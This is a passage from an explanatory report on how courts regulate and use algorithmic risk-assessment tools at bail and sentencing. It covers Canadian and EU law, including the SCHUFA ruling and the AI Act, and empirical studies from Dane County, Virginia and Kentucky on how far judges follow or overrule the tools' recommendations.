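Wisconsin allowed judges to use COMPAS at sentencing, with a warning that nobody had validated it on the state's population. Canada's Supreme Court was stricter about a similar lack of validation in *Ewert v. Canada* (2018). Jeffrey Ewert, a Métis man serving two life sentences, challenged five tools that the federal prison service used to assess psychopathy and the risk of reoffending. Researchers had developed and tested them mainly on non-Indigenous people. The prison service had considered the results when it set his security level, denied him escorted absences and decided whether to recommend parole. The ruling therefore concerns a prison service and does not bind judges at sentencing.

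A statute required the service to "take all reasonable steps" to make its information about prisoners as accurate as possible. Ewert's expert, the psychologist Stephen Hart, testified that the tools were probably biased to some degree when applied to Indigenous people, but he could not say whether the bias was tolerable or severe. The Federal Court of Appeal rejected the claim because Ewert had not shown that the tools were likely to produce false results. The Supreme Court held, by seven votes to two, that he did not have to show this. The service had known about the concern since 2000. It had studied some other tools and stopped using them for Indigenous prisoners, but it had done no research on these five. To keep using the five, it would at least have to study whether they worked differently for Indigenous prisoners.

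It makes sense to put this duty on the agency, which already has the records of thousands of prisoners. A prisoner has neither those records nor the money to analyse them. The dissenting judges thought the statute required the agency only to keep accurate records, including of test scores, and not to check the tests themselves.

Ewert's constitutional claims failed because he had not proved that the tools overestimated the risk posed by Indigenous prisoners. Loomis's constitutional claims had also failed. Much of the contrast between the two countries therefore comes from the Canadian statute. Without a similar law, an American defendant who raised the same doubts about a tool could still get only a warning in the presentence report.

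### Rules that require a human decision

Virginia's House Bill 1642, which took effect in July 2025, reserves decisions on pretrial release, sentencing and parole for the judge or other official in charge. It also leaves an AI tool's recommendations open to any challenge the law already permits. Montana's 2026 guide to its PSA matrix likewise lets judges depart from the matrix. A judge could apparently comply with both while approving every recommendation after a glance.

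European law has a broader version of the same rule. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, prohibits decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. It makes exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorises with suitable safeguards.

The Law Enforcement Directive, not the GDPR, governs how authorities that prosecute crimes or carry out sentences handle personal data. Article 11 requires EU countries to prohibit solely automated decisions that have an adverse legal effect on a person or significantly affect them, unless a law authorises such decisions and guarantees at least the right to human intervention. It also bans profiling that leads to discrimination on the basis of sensitive data, such as ethnic origin.

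A programme like Kentucky's Administrative Release might well be lawful under Article 11, since release is hardly an adverse effect. Using a tool in an ordinary bail hearing also seems lawful because a judge makes the order, though a 2023 ruling on credit scores makes this less certain.

### When the score is the decision

SCHUFA is a German company that scores how likely people are to repay their debts. A woman identified as OQ was refused a loan after SCHUFA sent a lender negative information about her. She asked to see her data and to have some of it erased. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret and said its clients made the decisions. Wisconsin had similarly defended COMPAS, whose formula was also secret, on the grounds that a judge made the decision.

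The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) rejected this defence in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). Article 22 applies to a decision that rests solely on automated processing and significantly affects the person. The court read "decision" broadly enough to include the calculation of a probability. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The CJEU held that when a lender "draws strongly" on a score in this way, producing the score is itself an automated decision, which is unlawful unless one of the exceptions applies.

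The court worried about a gap in protection. If the bank alone made a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain its method, and the bank could not explain a method it did not know. Loomis faced the same gap, because Northpointe would not explain the weights and Horne could not.

The ruling does not directly govern criminal courts, even in Europe, because it interprets the GDPR, while the Law Enforcement Directive covers criminal cases. A judge also has duties that a loan officer lacks, such as hearing the defence and giving reasons. A commentary on Verfassungsblog (2023) pointed out that the conclusion depended on the factual finding that low scores almost always led to refusal. Nobody could assume that bail judges follow risk scores as consistently.

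Still, Article 11 of the Directive also refers to decisions based solely on automated processing, so a defence lawyer could argue that the same reasoning applies. The lawyer would need evidence that judges detain people because of their scores, not just that people with high scores usually stay in jail. The court in *Loomis* looked at one judge's account of his own reasoning, whereas the CJEU looked at what usually happens after a low score. The CJEU's approach is the better test of who decides, although it requires data that few defendants could obtain.

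### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates AI systems and the organisations that supply or use them, but it may not cover every court tool. It applies to systems that infer how to produce an output such as a prediction, and its recitals exclude those that only carry out rules written by people. A machine-learning model would clearly count, but a fixed points table like the PSA's might not.

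Article 5 of the Act bans AI systems that predict whether someone will commit a crime solely by profiling them or assessing their personality. It exempts systems that support a human assessment of a person's involvement in a crime, if that assessment already rests on objective and verifiable facts. A detective with evidence against a suspect could use this exception. The exception fits a bail score badly, because the score estimates what a defendant will do next and doesn't help determine whether he committed the alleged crime.

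Some bail scores can still be legal. Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, includes tools that law enforcement authorities use to assess the risk of reoffending "not solely" on the basis of profiling, so legislators expected some of these tools to remain in use. The text does not specify what the assessment must include besides profiling. A list of past convictions might be enough, or an official might have to add a separate assessment of the person.

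Annex III also covers systems that help judges to research and interpret facts and law, or to apply the law to a case. A sentencing tool could fall into this category, and a probation service's tool could fall into the law enforcement category. Some listed systems are exempt from the high-risk rules because they do not materially influence decisions, but systems that profile people are never exempt, so a vendor could not avoid its duties by describing the score as mere advice.

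Under Article 14, the supplier of a high-risk system must design it so that the people who oversee it can understand its limits, remain aware of automation bias (which the Act mentions by name), and disregard or reverse its output. But the article does not require anyone to check whether overseers resist that bias. Article 86 may help defendants more. It gives people a right, which Loomis did not have, to an explanation of the role that a high-risk system played in a decision with legal or similarly significant effects on them.

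Article 26 comes closest to a legal duty to train judges. It requires an organisation that uses a high-risk system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. For a court tool, that would presumably include the judges who receive the scores. Article 4 contains a more general duty of "AI literacy", which covers staff who work with any AI system, high-risk or not.

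An amendment called the Digital Omnibus on AI changed both the timetable and the literacy duty. It took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates for high-risk systems.

| Part of the AI Act | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Ban on predicting crime solely from profiling (Article 5) | 2 February 2025 |
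| AI literacy (Article 4) | 2 February 2025, in a weaker form since 27 July 2026 |
| High-risk uses in Annex III, including justice and law enforcement, with the duties in Articles 14 and 26 | 2 December 2027, postponed from 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk AI built into regulated products, which would rarely include a court tool | 2 August 2028 |

Article 4 originally required organisations to do their best to ensure that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* explains that organisations must still promote adequate knowledge of AI but no longer have to ensure a specific level. Until December 2027, a European court that uses a risk tool has only this weaker duty under the Act. The stronger duty in Article 26 will then apply, but it does not specify what the training must cover, how long it should last or how to test whether a judge has understood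 it.

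## How far do judges follow the tool?

Critics of court risk tools fear that automation bias will lead judges to approve whatever the tool recommends. Court records seem to offer an easy test, which is to count how often the judge's order matches the recommendation. The result is the agreement rate:

agreement rate = cases where the order matches the recommendation ÷ all cases

But a judge who never saw the recommendation would still match it some of the time. The critics are really worried about influence. Where there are only two possible orders, such as release on a signature or cash bail, a simple measure of it is:

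influence = agreement rate when the judge sees the recommendation − agreement rate when the judge does not

A court's records are enough to calculate how often judges agree with the tool. Measuring how much the tool influences them also requires a second set of similar cases, in which staff worked out the recommendation but didn't show it to the judge.

A randomised trial of the PSA in Dane County, Wisconsin, produced both sets. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) compares the orders in 1,891 of its cases with the recommendation from the county's release matrix, either a signature bond or cash bail.

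| Recommendation | Orders that matched, report withheld | Orders that matched, report shown |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | 510 of 599 (85.1%) | 543 of 613 (88.6%) |
| Cash bail | 149 of 344 (43.3%) | 173 of 335 (51.6%) |
| **All cases** | **659 of 943 (69.9%)** | **716 of 948 (75.5%)** |

The influence was about 5.6 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.0, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to 10.

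The 75% agreement in the last column overstates the tool's influence, because judges' orders matched its recommendation in 69.9% of cases even when they did not have the report. A judge who gave everyone a signature bond without reading any report would have matched in 64% of cases, since that was the recommendation for 1,212 of the 1,891 people. Providing the report raised agreement by 5.6 points out of a possible 30, which is an influence of about 0.19 on the 0-to-1 scale that Green and Chen used in their online experiment.

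A county's overall bail figures can mislead in the other direction, by hiding a tool's effect. Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, analysed data from the same stage of the trial and counted 705 signature bonds in each group. The report seems to have moved some people from cash bail to a signature bond and a nearly equal number from a signature bond to cash bail, which left the total unchanged.

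### The Dane County trial

A court commissioner, rather than a judge, conducts first hearings in Dane County. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF System* (Greiner, Halen and colleagues, 2020) reports that one commissioner, Jason Hanson, conducted the "overwhelming majority" of the hearings in the trial, which makes it close to a study of one person's decisions. Hanson mainly chose between a signature bond and cash bail, and he knew that a high cash amount might keep someone in jail until the case ended.

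Case numbers determined which cases got a report. A clerk numbered each new case, and staff calculated the PSA for all of them. For even-numbered cases, staff printed the scores, the recommendation and the supporting record for Hanson and both lawyers, while the software blocked printing for odd-numbered ones. Everyone in the courtroom could see the case number, so a missing report was easy to notice, and officials could think of no way to manipulate the numbering. The trial ran from mid-2017 to the end of 2019, and researchers then followed each case for two years.

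The report had a good chance of influencing Hanson. Each hearing lasted three to seven minutes, and he read the report along with the charges and the police affidavit. If a prosecutor asked for something different from the recommendation, Hanson would ask why. If nobody mentioned the scores, the staff member who had prepared them often spoke up.

In the final results, published in January 2024 as *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*, Danser, Greiner and colleagues report that showing judges the tool's report moved their decisions modestly towards its recommendations. Their example is people who scored 5 out of 6 for new criminal activity, as did the 21-year-old accused of taking a laptop.

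| Order for people with a new-crime score of 5 | Report withheld | Report shown |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | 58% | 45% |
| Cash bail of $500 or less | 19% | 30% |
| Cash bail above $500 | 23% | 25% |

Out of 100 such people, about 13 lost a signature bond because of the report, and most of them had to find up to $500 instead, which is a real cost for someone with no savings. In the first year of data, Greiner and colleagues also found that the report made Hanson's decisions about the type and amount of bail more uniform, a change they describe as strong.

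The report made no detectable difference to what happened afterwards. Police arrested 28% of people for a new crime when Hanson had the report and 27% when he did not, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Missed court dates, new violent crime, days in jail and measures of racial fairness showed no statistically significant change either. Shortly before the trial ended, Hanson had told a researcher that he would "be astonished" if the report made no difference to such outcomes.

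Danser and colleagues offer two explanations and say that neither is certain. One is that the PSA did not sort people well in Dane County. Among people released at some point before their case ended, those with high failure-to-appear scores missed court only slightly more often than those with low ones. But this comparison leaves out anyone who stayed in jail throughout. If those people were the riskiest of the high scorers, the PSA would look less accurate than it was.

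The second explanation is that bail made little difference. They estimate that only about 5% of people would miss court or offend on a signature bond but not on, say, a low cash bail. The other 95% would behave the same way under either order. If the report changes 6 orders in 100, and 5 people in 100 respond to the order, then the report changes the outcome in roughly 3 cases in 1,000, provided the two are unrelated. A trial of a few thousand hearings could not detect an effect that small. Even with a far more accurate tool, or a commissioner who followed it far more closely, the choice of order would still matter for only about 5% of people.

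The trial may also understate the tool's influence on Hanson. He told the researchers that as he got used to the PSA, he became better at guessing the scores he couldn't see. Some people came before him several times, with a report at one hearing and none at the next, which would have made guessing easier. Any correct guess makes the two groups more alike. The trial also compared hearings with and without a report, rather than counties with and without the PSA. If two years of reading reports had taught Hanson to give pending charges more weight in every case, the comparison would miss that change because it would appear in both groups.

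How far judges seem to follow the tool also depends on what their decisions are compared with. The 5.6 points measure movement towards the matrix's recommendation, but Hanson paid more attention to the scores. He doubted that the matrix was based on evidence and suspected that it came out of a debate about community standards. He may have been right about the debate, since each county writes its own matrix.

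Dane County ended randomization before the results were available. In a memo dated 20 December 2019, *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*, Clark-Bernhardt (2019) announced that from 3 January 2020 staff would print the report for every eligible defendant in custody.

Imai and colleagues believed this was the first randomised trial of algorithmic risk scores in real criminal cases. By 2020, the same Harvard group had begun three more trials in another state. These randomise people rather than hearings, so a defendant who returns to court stays in the same group. Danser and colleagues are checking whether their two explanations hold elsewhere and have promised Dane County the combined results.

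### Sentencing in Virginia

The best evidence on sentencing comes from Virginia, which added a risk assessment tool to its sentencing guidelines in the early 2000s. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) found that judges changed their sentences in response to the tool but often departed from its recommendations. They found no detectable improvement in public safety or incarceration rates. Many of the details are in their 2019 working paper of the same title, and its figures may differ somewhat from those in the final article.

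The state used risk scores in two kinds of sentencing recommendation, both of which judges could ignore. For people convicted of non-violent felonies such as drug offences, larceny and fraud, a low score led to a recommendation to divert them from jail or prison. For sex offenders, a high score raised the upper end of the recommended sentence.

In Virginia, Stevenson and Doleac compared offenders who scored just below and just above a cutoff, because nobody had withheld scores at random. People on either side of the "low risk" cutoff are much alike, but only those below it are recommended for diversion, so any jump in sentences there is probably due to the recommendation. Non-violent offenders just below the cutoff were 6 percentage points less likely to be locked up than those just above it, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. Sex offenders just above their own cutoff were 6 percentage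 points more likely to be locked up, and their sentences were 34% longer.

In Virginia, fewer than half of the people recommended for diversion got it, so the agreement rate was low. Dane County's was high, yet the recommendation changed decisions by about 6 points in both places. The two estimates are not strictly comparable, because Virginia's covers only people near a cutoff, but they show that an agreement rate is a poor measure of influence.

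To find the overall effect, Stevenson and Doleac compared people who were eligible for the non-violent assessment with people who were not, before and after it began. This comparison cancels out other changes in sentencing that affected both groups, such as a general turn towards leniency. In the article's *Online Appendix*, Stevenson and Doleac (2023) report results for about 64,600 defendants convicted in fiscal years 2001 to 2004. The chance of incarceration rose by 1.0 percentage point and the chance of a new felony conviction within three years rose by 0.8 points, but neither increase was statistically significant. When they widened the window to six or eight years of data, reoffending rose by about 1 point, and the evidence for an increase was slightly stronger.

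Judges seem to have sent more high scorers and fewer low scorers to jail or prison, and the total stayed the same. If the scores had given judges useful information, reoffending should have fallen. Judges also appeared to use the scores less over time. Stevenson and Doleac take this as a sign that judges did not find them useful. That is plausible, but judges might also have lost interest in a useful tool once it was no longer new.

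For sex offenders, the guidelines only authorised longer sentences for high scorers, and those sentences did get longer. But sentences for low scorers fell by more, so sex offenders as a group were less likely to be locked up and served shorter terms than before, the opposite of what the state's sentencing commission had wanted.

#### Who benefited when judges departed

Virginia's judges departed from the tool in ways that varied with defendants' age and race. The appendix compares people who had the same risk score, recommended sentence under the guidelines and judge. Young defendants received sentences about 23% shorter than older ones, and Black defendants received sentences about 12% longer than other defendants.

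Youth raises a person's risk score because young people reoffend more, but judges have long treated it as a reason for mercy because they regard young people as less to blame. A judge who gives a 20-year-old a lighter sentence than the score suggests may have understood the prediction and considered something else more important. According to the working paper, the tool still raised the chance of incarceration for defendants under 23 by 4 percentage points relative to older ones. The increase would have been 15 points if judges had followed every recommendation.

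The gap for black defendants is harder to defend, because the law does not treat race as a reason for a longer sentence. The comparison does not prove that judges discriminated, since the records leave out much of what a judge sees. Statewide, Stevenson and Doleac found no evidence that the tool had widened racial disparities, although they could not rule out a moderate increase in sentence lengths for black defendants. Disparities grew in the courts where judges responded most to a low score. Black defendants had higher scores, and these judges were also more likely to be lenient with high-scoring white defendants than with black defendants who had the same scores.

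#### If judges had obeyed

Stevenson and Doleac simulated what would have happened in Virginia if judges had followed every recommendation. In the published article, they conclude that fewer people would have gone to jail or prison, but young people would have received longer sentences.

How many fewer people would be incarcerated depends on how the simulation defines following the tool, because a recommendation for diversion doesn't specify the alternative sentence. In one version, every low-risk person serves no time at all, and the incarceration rate falls by 19 percentage points. In another, low-risk people who were facing prison get a year in jail instead, and the rate falls by 7 points. A further version also gives each high-risk person the average sentence for similar cases, and the rate rises by 5 points, presumably because the average is never zero and so nobody in that group avoids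 jail. The claim that strict adherence would reduce incarceration therefore rests partly on assumptions about sentences that no tool recommended. The simulations also hold everyone else's behaviour fixed, though prosecutors might well have offered different plea deals if the score determined the sentence.

The tool was also a weak predictor, with an AUC of 0.579, only slightly better than the 0.5 of random guessing. Stevenson and Doleac built a random forest with far more information, including race, and reached only 0.591, so better software would not have made the policy succeed. They point out that everyone in the sample had committed a fairly similar, low-level offence, which makes people harder to tell apart by risk.

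### When judges are harsher than the tool

In Dane County, Hanson tended to be more lenient than the recommendation. When he had the report and disagreed with it, he chose a signature bond over recommended cash bail in 162 cases and did the reverse in only 70. By contrast, Copp, Casey and colleagues (2022) found in *Pretrial risk assessment instruments in practice* that judges in a large county in the southeastern United States often replaced the recommendation with something more punitive, frequently a demand for money, and especially for Black and Latino defendants. After that county adopted its tool, time in detention hardly fell and release without money hardly became more common, which Copp and colleagues attribute largely to the judges' discretion.

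They also found that departures were associated with more failures before trial. The harsher terms might have caused these failures, for instance because people lost their jobs after a week in jail. Or judges might have departed in cases where they correctly expected trouble. It is hard to separate these explanations using court records alone.

The opposite directions probably reflect the recommendations more than the temperament of judges. Dane County's matrix recommended cash bail for 36% of people, in a court that imposed it on 25%. When a matrix is stricter or more lenient than local habit, judges will depart from it in the direction of that habit.

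New York City has a generous tool. Data Collaborative for Justice's *Release Assessment Report* (2025) covers 2021 to 2023, when the city's assessment recommended release on recognizance for 88% of people. It did so even for 79% of people charged with a violent felony, because most of them were likely to return to court. Judges did not defer to it in those cases. Data Collaborative for Justice's *Alignment with New York City's Pretrial Release Assessment* reports that judges granted the recommended release in violent felony cases to 26% of Black people, 32% of Hispanic people and 43% of white people. Further analysis linked the gap to judges giving extra weight to facts such as criminal history, which the assessment had already counted and which are correlated with race.

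New York's figures are agreement rates with no comparison group, so they cannot show whether the assessment influenced anyone. An overall rate can also hide very different patterns of decisions. A New York judge who released everyone would agree with the tool 88% of the time, and a judge who refused release in every violent felony case could still have a fairly high agreement rate.

Judges in the same building can differ as much in how often they follow the tool as judges in different states. In *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment*, Anwar, Engberg and colleagues (2024) measured how often individual judges released people when the tool recommended it. Fifteen percent of the judges did so less than 40% of the time, and 22% did so more than 70% of the time. A judge's age, previous occupation and area explained some of the variation, but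 half of the variation was unrelated to anything the researchers could observe about the judge.

Advancing Pretrial's *Pretrial Research Highlights in 2024* describes findings from Pittsburgh Municipal Court, where cases were assigned to judges at random from 2017 to 2019, which makes it fair to compare outcomes across judges. The judges who followed release recommendations most often released more than three times as many people as those who followed them least, and recidivism rates did not differ between the two groups of defendants. Racial disparities in detention were also smaller among judges who followed the recommendations more.

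That is good evidence that Pittsburgh's stricter judges could have released more people safely, but much weaker evidence about the tool. A lenient judge will agree with most release recommendations whether or not she reads them, so the judges who appear to follow the tool may largely be those who release more people anyway. Random assignment of cases does not solve this, because it allows comparisons between different judges rather than between the same judge's decisions with and without a recommendation.

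### The fear of automatic deference

The judges in these studies often overruled their tools. Hanson gave a signature bond to 48% of the people for whom the report in front of him recommended cash bail. Virginia's judges rejected most recommendations for diversion. In a study summarised in NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*, bail judges overrode 54% of recommendations to detain but only 12% of recommendations to release. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi also report high override rates in their review, and conclude that risk tools have so far had "at most modest effects" on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

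The European court's ruling on SCHUFA depended on lenders refusing applicants with low credit scores in almost all cases. In Dane County, when the tool recommended cash bail, Commissioner Hanson imposed it in 52% of cases after seeing the recommendation and in 43% without seeing it. A defence lawyer with those figures would struggle to show that the commissioner "draws strongly" on the tool.

From this evidence, the fear that judges in general will rubber-stamp a score looks exaggerated. The evidence better supports the disappointment of reformers, who hoped the tools would reduce jail populations or crime. The tools did neither in Virginia, Dane County or Copp's southeastern county.

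A small average effect can include some very large individual ones. If showing judges a report changes 6 orders in 100, the 94 unchanged orders do not weaken a complaint from one of the 6 people affected. Paul Zilly would be one of them, because his judge said that he would probably have given a shorter prison term without COMPAS.

A judge can also use a score that has no effect on the order. Esthappan (2025), in *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, interviewed judges in four large American criminal courts and describes them as using the scores strategically to handle competing institutional pressures. If a judge has already decided to release someone and cites a low score to justify the decision, the case counts towards the agreement rate even though the score didn't influence the decision. The score may still matter a great deal to how the judge defends the order later.

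The evidence is also narrow, and nearly all of it comes from the United States. The one randomised trial with final results mostly tested a single commissioner, who liked the PSA and knew that researchers were studying his hearings. Virginia's results concern a simple points table from more than twenty years ago. None of these field studies measures the influence of COMPAS, or of a recommendation backed by statute, as in Kentucky. Judges might defer far more than in Dane County if their court made the recommendation a presumptive rule or asked them to justify every departure to a supervisor.

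These studies also do not test whether judges check a tool's output for errors. Hanson overruled many recommendations, but that does not show whether he would have noticed if staff had entered someone else's conviction or missed a dismissed charge. Finding out would require giving judges reports with known errors and counting how many they caught.

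## Why does a recommendation move judges, and why do they overrule it?

Kentucky has scored arrested people for risk since 1976, according to *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025), an article for the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis. In 2011, House Bill 463 recommended release without money bail for low- and moderate-risk defendants but did not change the scoring formula. Any change in judges' decisions after the law is therefore evidence about the effect of the recommendation, separate from the effect of the risk score.

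The tool at the time, the Kentucky Pretrial Risk Assessment, had twelve yes-or-no questions. The 21-year-old accused of stealing a laptop would have got 7 points for his pending charge, 2 for his misdemeanor conviction and 2 for the hearing he missed. His total of 11 was a moderate score, assuming the theft was not one of the more serious classes of felony. He would have got 2 more points if pretrial officers could not verify that he had lived in the area for a year. To do so, they had to reach at least five people through his phone who would confirm it. If he also had no job, studies or other means of support, he would have got 1 more point and reached 14, where the high band began.

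The judge would have heard "moderate" and a recommendation against money bail if this man had scored 13, but "high" and no recommendation if he had scored 14. The only difference between the two scores is whether he can show a means of support.

### Bail changed more than release

The economist Megan Stevenson was the first to study the law, in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018). In a policy brief for the American Constitution Society, Stevenson and Doleac (2018) report that the share of low- and moderate-risk defendants released before trial rose from 63% to 67%. The share would have reached 100% if judges had followed every recommendation. Within a couple of years, the release rate had fallen below its pre-reform level.

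Albright found a much larger change in the type of bail that judges set at the first decision. Before the law, judges released low- and moderate-risk defendants without requiring money in 31% of cases, and the law raised that share by about 15 percentage points.

Both results can be right, because many people who are given money bail pay it and are released. Before the law, judges granted release without money to about 31 in 100 people in this group, yet 63 in 100 got out. So about half of those released must have paid, though this comparison is rough because the two studies use different samples. If a judge stops asking for $500 from someone who would have paid it, the type of bail changes but the release rate does not, so the change does very little to reduce the number of people in jail. The defendant still benefits, particularly in Kentucky, which bans commercial bail bonds and so leaves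 people to find the money themselves.

### Separating the advice from the forecast

Besides changing bail, House Bill 463 required police to issue citations instead of making arrests for many misdemeanors, which could have altered the mix of people who reached a judge. Albright therefore dropped the offences affected by that change. She also kept only decisions made between 18 March 2011, when the state last adjusted the formula, and the end of June 2013, just before it switched to the PSA. That left more than 130,000 cases.

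Her first method is called difference-in-differences. High-risk defendants got no recommendation before or after the law, so they show what would have happened to bail anyway:

effect = change in lenient bail for low and moderate risk − change in lenient bail for high risk

"Lenient bail" here means release without a demand for money. Its use barely changed for high-risk people, so nearly all of the rise for the others counts as an effect of the law. The method assumes that, without the law, lenient bail would have changed by the same amount in both groups. Albright found no sign that the groups were diverging beforehand, but she had less than three months of earlier data.

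The effect was between 10 and 20 percentage points at every score from 0 to 13. For defendants with a score of 0, the lenient bail rate rose 14.8 points from 60%. For those with a score of 13, it rose 10.1 points from 18%, a much larger increase relative to the starting rate.

The second method compares people just either side of the line between moderate and high risk. Someone with a 13 is nearly the same risk as someone with a 14, so a jump in leniency between them should come from how the system treats them. But the recommendation is one of several things that change at that line. The judge also hears a different label, and people just above the line are more likely to have a past felony conviction. Both of these differences existed before June 2011, so Albright measured the jump in each period and subtracted the first from the second. This leaves the part that appeared when the recommendation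 was introduced.

| Jump in lenient bail just below the line, in percentage points | Moderate/high line | Low/moderate line |
|---|---|---|
| Before the law | 6.5 | 7.9 |
| After the law | 12.7 | 9.9 |
| Difference | 6.2 | 2.0 |

The law required officers to tell judges the risk level, which had previously been optional. Part of the 6.2 points could therefore come from some judges hearing the risk level for the first time, rather than from the recommendation.

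The right-hand column helps to estimate how often judges were already using the risk levels. People at the top of the low band and the bottom of the moderate band get the same advice (none before the law, release without money after it), so the jump between them can only reflect the label. That jump was 7.9 points when officers could leave the label out and 9.9 when they had to include it. The ratio is 0.80, and Albright concludes that judges were already using the risk levels in about 80% of cases.

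In the other 20%, the label was new. If L is the effect of being called moderate instead of high, the effect of the recommendation alone is:

R = 6.2 − 0.20 × L

L is unknown, but it should not be negative, since nobody expects a judge to be harsher because a defendant is only moderate risk. It also cannot be more than 8.1 points, because 80% of it has to fit within the 6.5-point jump seen before the law. With L between 0 and 8.1, the formula gives an R between 4.6 and 6.2 points. People with a score of 14 got lenient bail 16% of the time, so the recommendation made lenient bail 30 to 40% more common for people near the line.

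The "30 to 40%" is a relative increase, meaning that about 21 or 22 people in 100 got lenient bail instead of 16. The range reflects only the uncertainty about L. The calculation treats the measured jumps as exact, although those from before the law are noisy because they rest on few cases, and it assumes that judges used the labels equally often at both lines.

Albright did a simpler and more persuasive check on people arrested for a misdemeanor who scored 0, meaning they had no past convictions, missed hearings or pending cases. Any judge could see that they were low risk, so the label added almost no information. Yet the share given lenient bail rose by 14 to 15 percentage points, from 66%. It is hard to attribute that rise to judges learning something about the defendants.

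Sentencing guidelines, which also turn facts about a case into a suggested outcome, provide older evidence of the same kind. Albright cites a 2012 study by Bushway, Owens and Piehl that used arithmetic mistakes in the guideline calculations. When a mistake made the recommended sentence too high or too low, the actual sentence tended to move in the same direction, even though the judges presumably had the facts needed to spot the mistake. Guidelines are not risk scores, but the result is a reason to worry about the effect of staff entering the wrong conviction into a risk tool.

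### A cheaper mistake

Albright suggests that a recommendation matters even to a judge who already has the forecast because it changes who gets the blame. McKay explains that everyone can see the mistake when a judge releases someone who then commits a crime, but nobody finds out when a judge jails someone who would have come back to court and stayed out of trouble. McKay describes Keith White, whom police in Fayette County, Kentucky, arrested in August 2018 on drug, gun and traffic charges. White could not pay the $7,500 bail the judge set and spent 83 days in jail before trial, so nobody can know what he would have done if released.

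In Albright's model, the judge compares the expected cost of each choice to her own reputation. Money bail costs her something if it leaves the defendant in jail. Lenient bail costs her something if the defendant misses court or is arrested again. If she demands money and the defendant pays it and then offends, the model gives her no blame, because she looks to have been right to be strict. So she sets money bail when:

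chance of jail × cost of jailing < chance of misconduct × cost of misconduct after lenient bail

The numbers below are invented. The columns differ only in how much blame the judge expects if a lenient decision goes wrong.

| | No recommendation | Lenient bail recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that money bail leads to jail | 50% | 50% |
| Cost to the judge of jailing him | 20 | 20 |
| **Expected cost of money bail** | **10** | **10** |
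| Chance of misconduct if released | 20% | 20% |
| Cost to the judge of that misconduct | 100 | 40 |
| **Expected cost of lenient bail** | **20** | **8** |
| Cheaper choice for the judge | Money bail | Lenient bail |

Her estimate of the defendant's risk is 20% in both columns. Without the recommendation, she demands money from anyone whose risk is above 10% (10 ÷ 100). With it, she accepts a risk of up to 25% (10 ÷ 40), because she can say that the legislature advised the release. The recommendation therefore changes her decision only for defendants between 10% and 25%, who get lenient bail because of it.

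After recommendations were introduced, leniency rose for low- and moderate-risk people and stayed flat for high-risk people, who got no recommendation. The model predicts this pattern if recommendations reduce the blame judges face. If recommendations only carried information, judges who already knew the risk levels should have carried on as before.

That is good evidence that advice has an effect of its own, but weaker evidence that blame is the reason. Judges may have followed the recommendation because it was in a statute and they thought they should respect the legislature's wishes. Some may have thought "moderate" was worse than it was, and taken the recommendation as guidance on what it meant. A few may have wanted to avoid giving a reason. Each of these would produce the same rise in lenient bail. Albright says only that the results are "consistent with" her theory, and the abstract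 on the Minneapolis Fed's website describes the mechanism more loosely, as a change in "the cost of certain decisions", which could mean blame, effort or discomfort at ignoring the law.

Albright cites a similar result in immigration detention. David Hausman found that releases by US Immigration and Customs Enforcement fell by 50% after the agency's tool stopped recommending release. But the agency changed the tool's predictions at the same time, so researchers cannot separate the effect of the recommendation from that of the prediction, as they can in Kentucky.

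### Judges before an election

If blame matters, judges should respond differently when voters are paying attention. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) studied bail judges who faced competitive partisan elections. Just before an election, judges up for re-election became much more likely to follow the tool's recommendation to detain high-risk defendants. Their release decisions returned to normal shortly afterwards. Rates of pretrial misconduct changed little.

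This fits the blame theory well. A judge who releases someone the tool has labelled dangerous is in a bad position if that person reoffends in the last week of a campaign. Albright quotes a school therapist who faced a similar choice about a patient flagged as high risk: "you're just going to let them go?"

It also fits a simpler explanation, that judges become harsher before elections whatever a tool recommends. Stevenson and Doleac cite earlier research in which judges gave longer sentences as re-election approached. A judge who is getting tougher on everyone will agree more often with advice to detain, even if she never looks at it. Checking how the same judges respond to advice to release would help separate the two explanations. Following that advice more closely too would suggest that they are using the tool to protect themselves from blame, while following it less would suggest that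 they are just getting tougher.

Elected judges face public pressure to detain, so following a tool's recommendation to detain is also politically safe. Kentucky's recommendation to release went against that pressure. Judges who followed it took a visible risk, and it gave them only partial protection if the release went badly. A newspaper can still name the judge who released someone, and few voters will care that the legislature set a threshold at 14 points.

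Stevenson and Doleac think that how states choose judges may matter more than the tool. The governors of Kentucky and New Jersey both supported reform in that period, but Kentucky's judges must win elections to get and keep their jobs, while in New Jersey the governor appoints judges. New Jersey's jail population plummeted after it adopted a risk tool. Their explanation is plausible, but New Jersey adopted the tool as part of a wider bail reform, and comparing two states isn't enough to tell which difference mattered.

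### Why judges still overrule it

Although the legislature backed the advice, the typical Kentucky judge rejected it most of the time. Stevenson and Doleac found that the median judge granted release without money to only 37% of low- and moderate-risk defendants. Some judges did so for more than 70%, and some almost never did. A defendant's chance of such a release therefore depended heavily on which judge decided the case.

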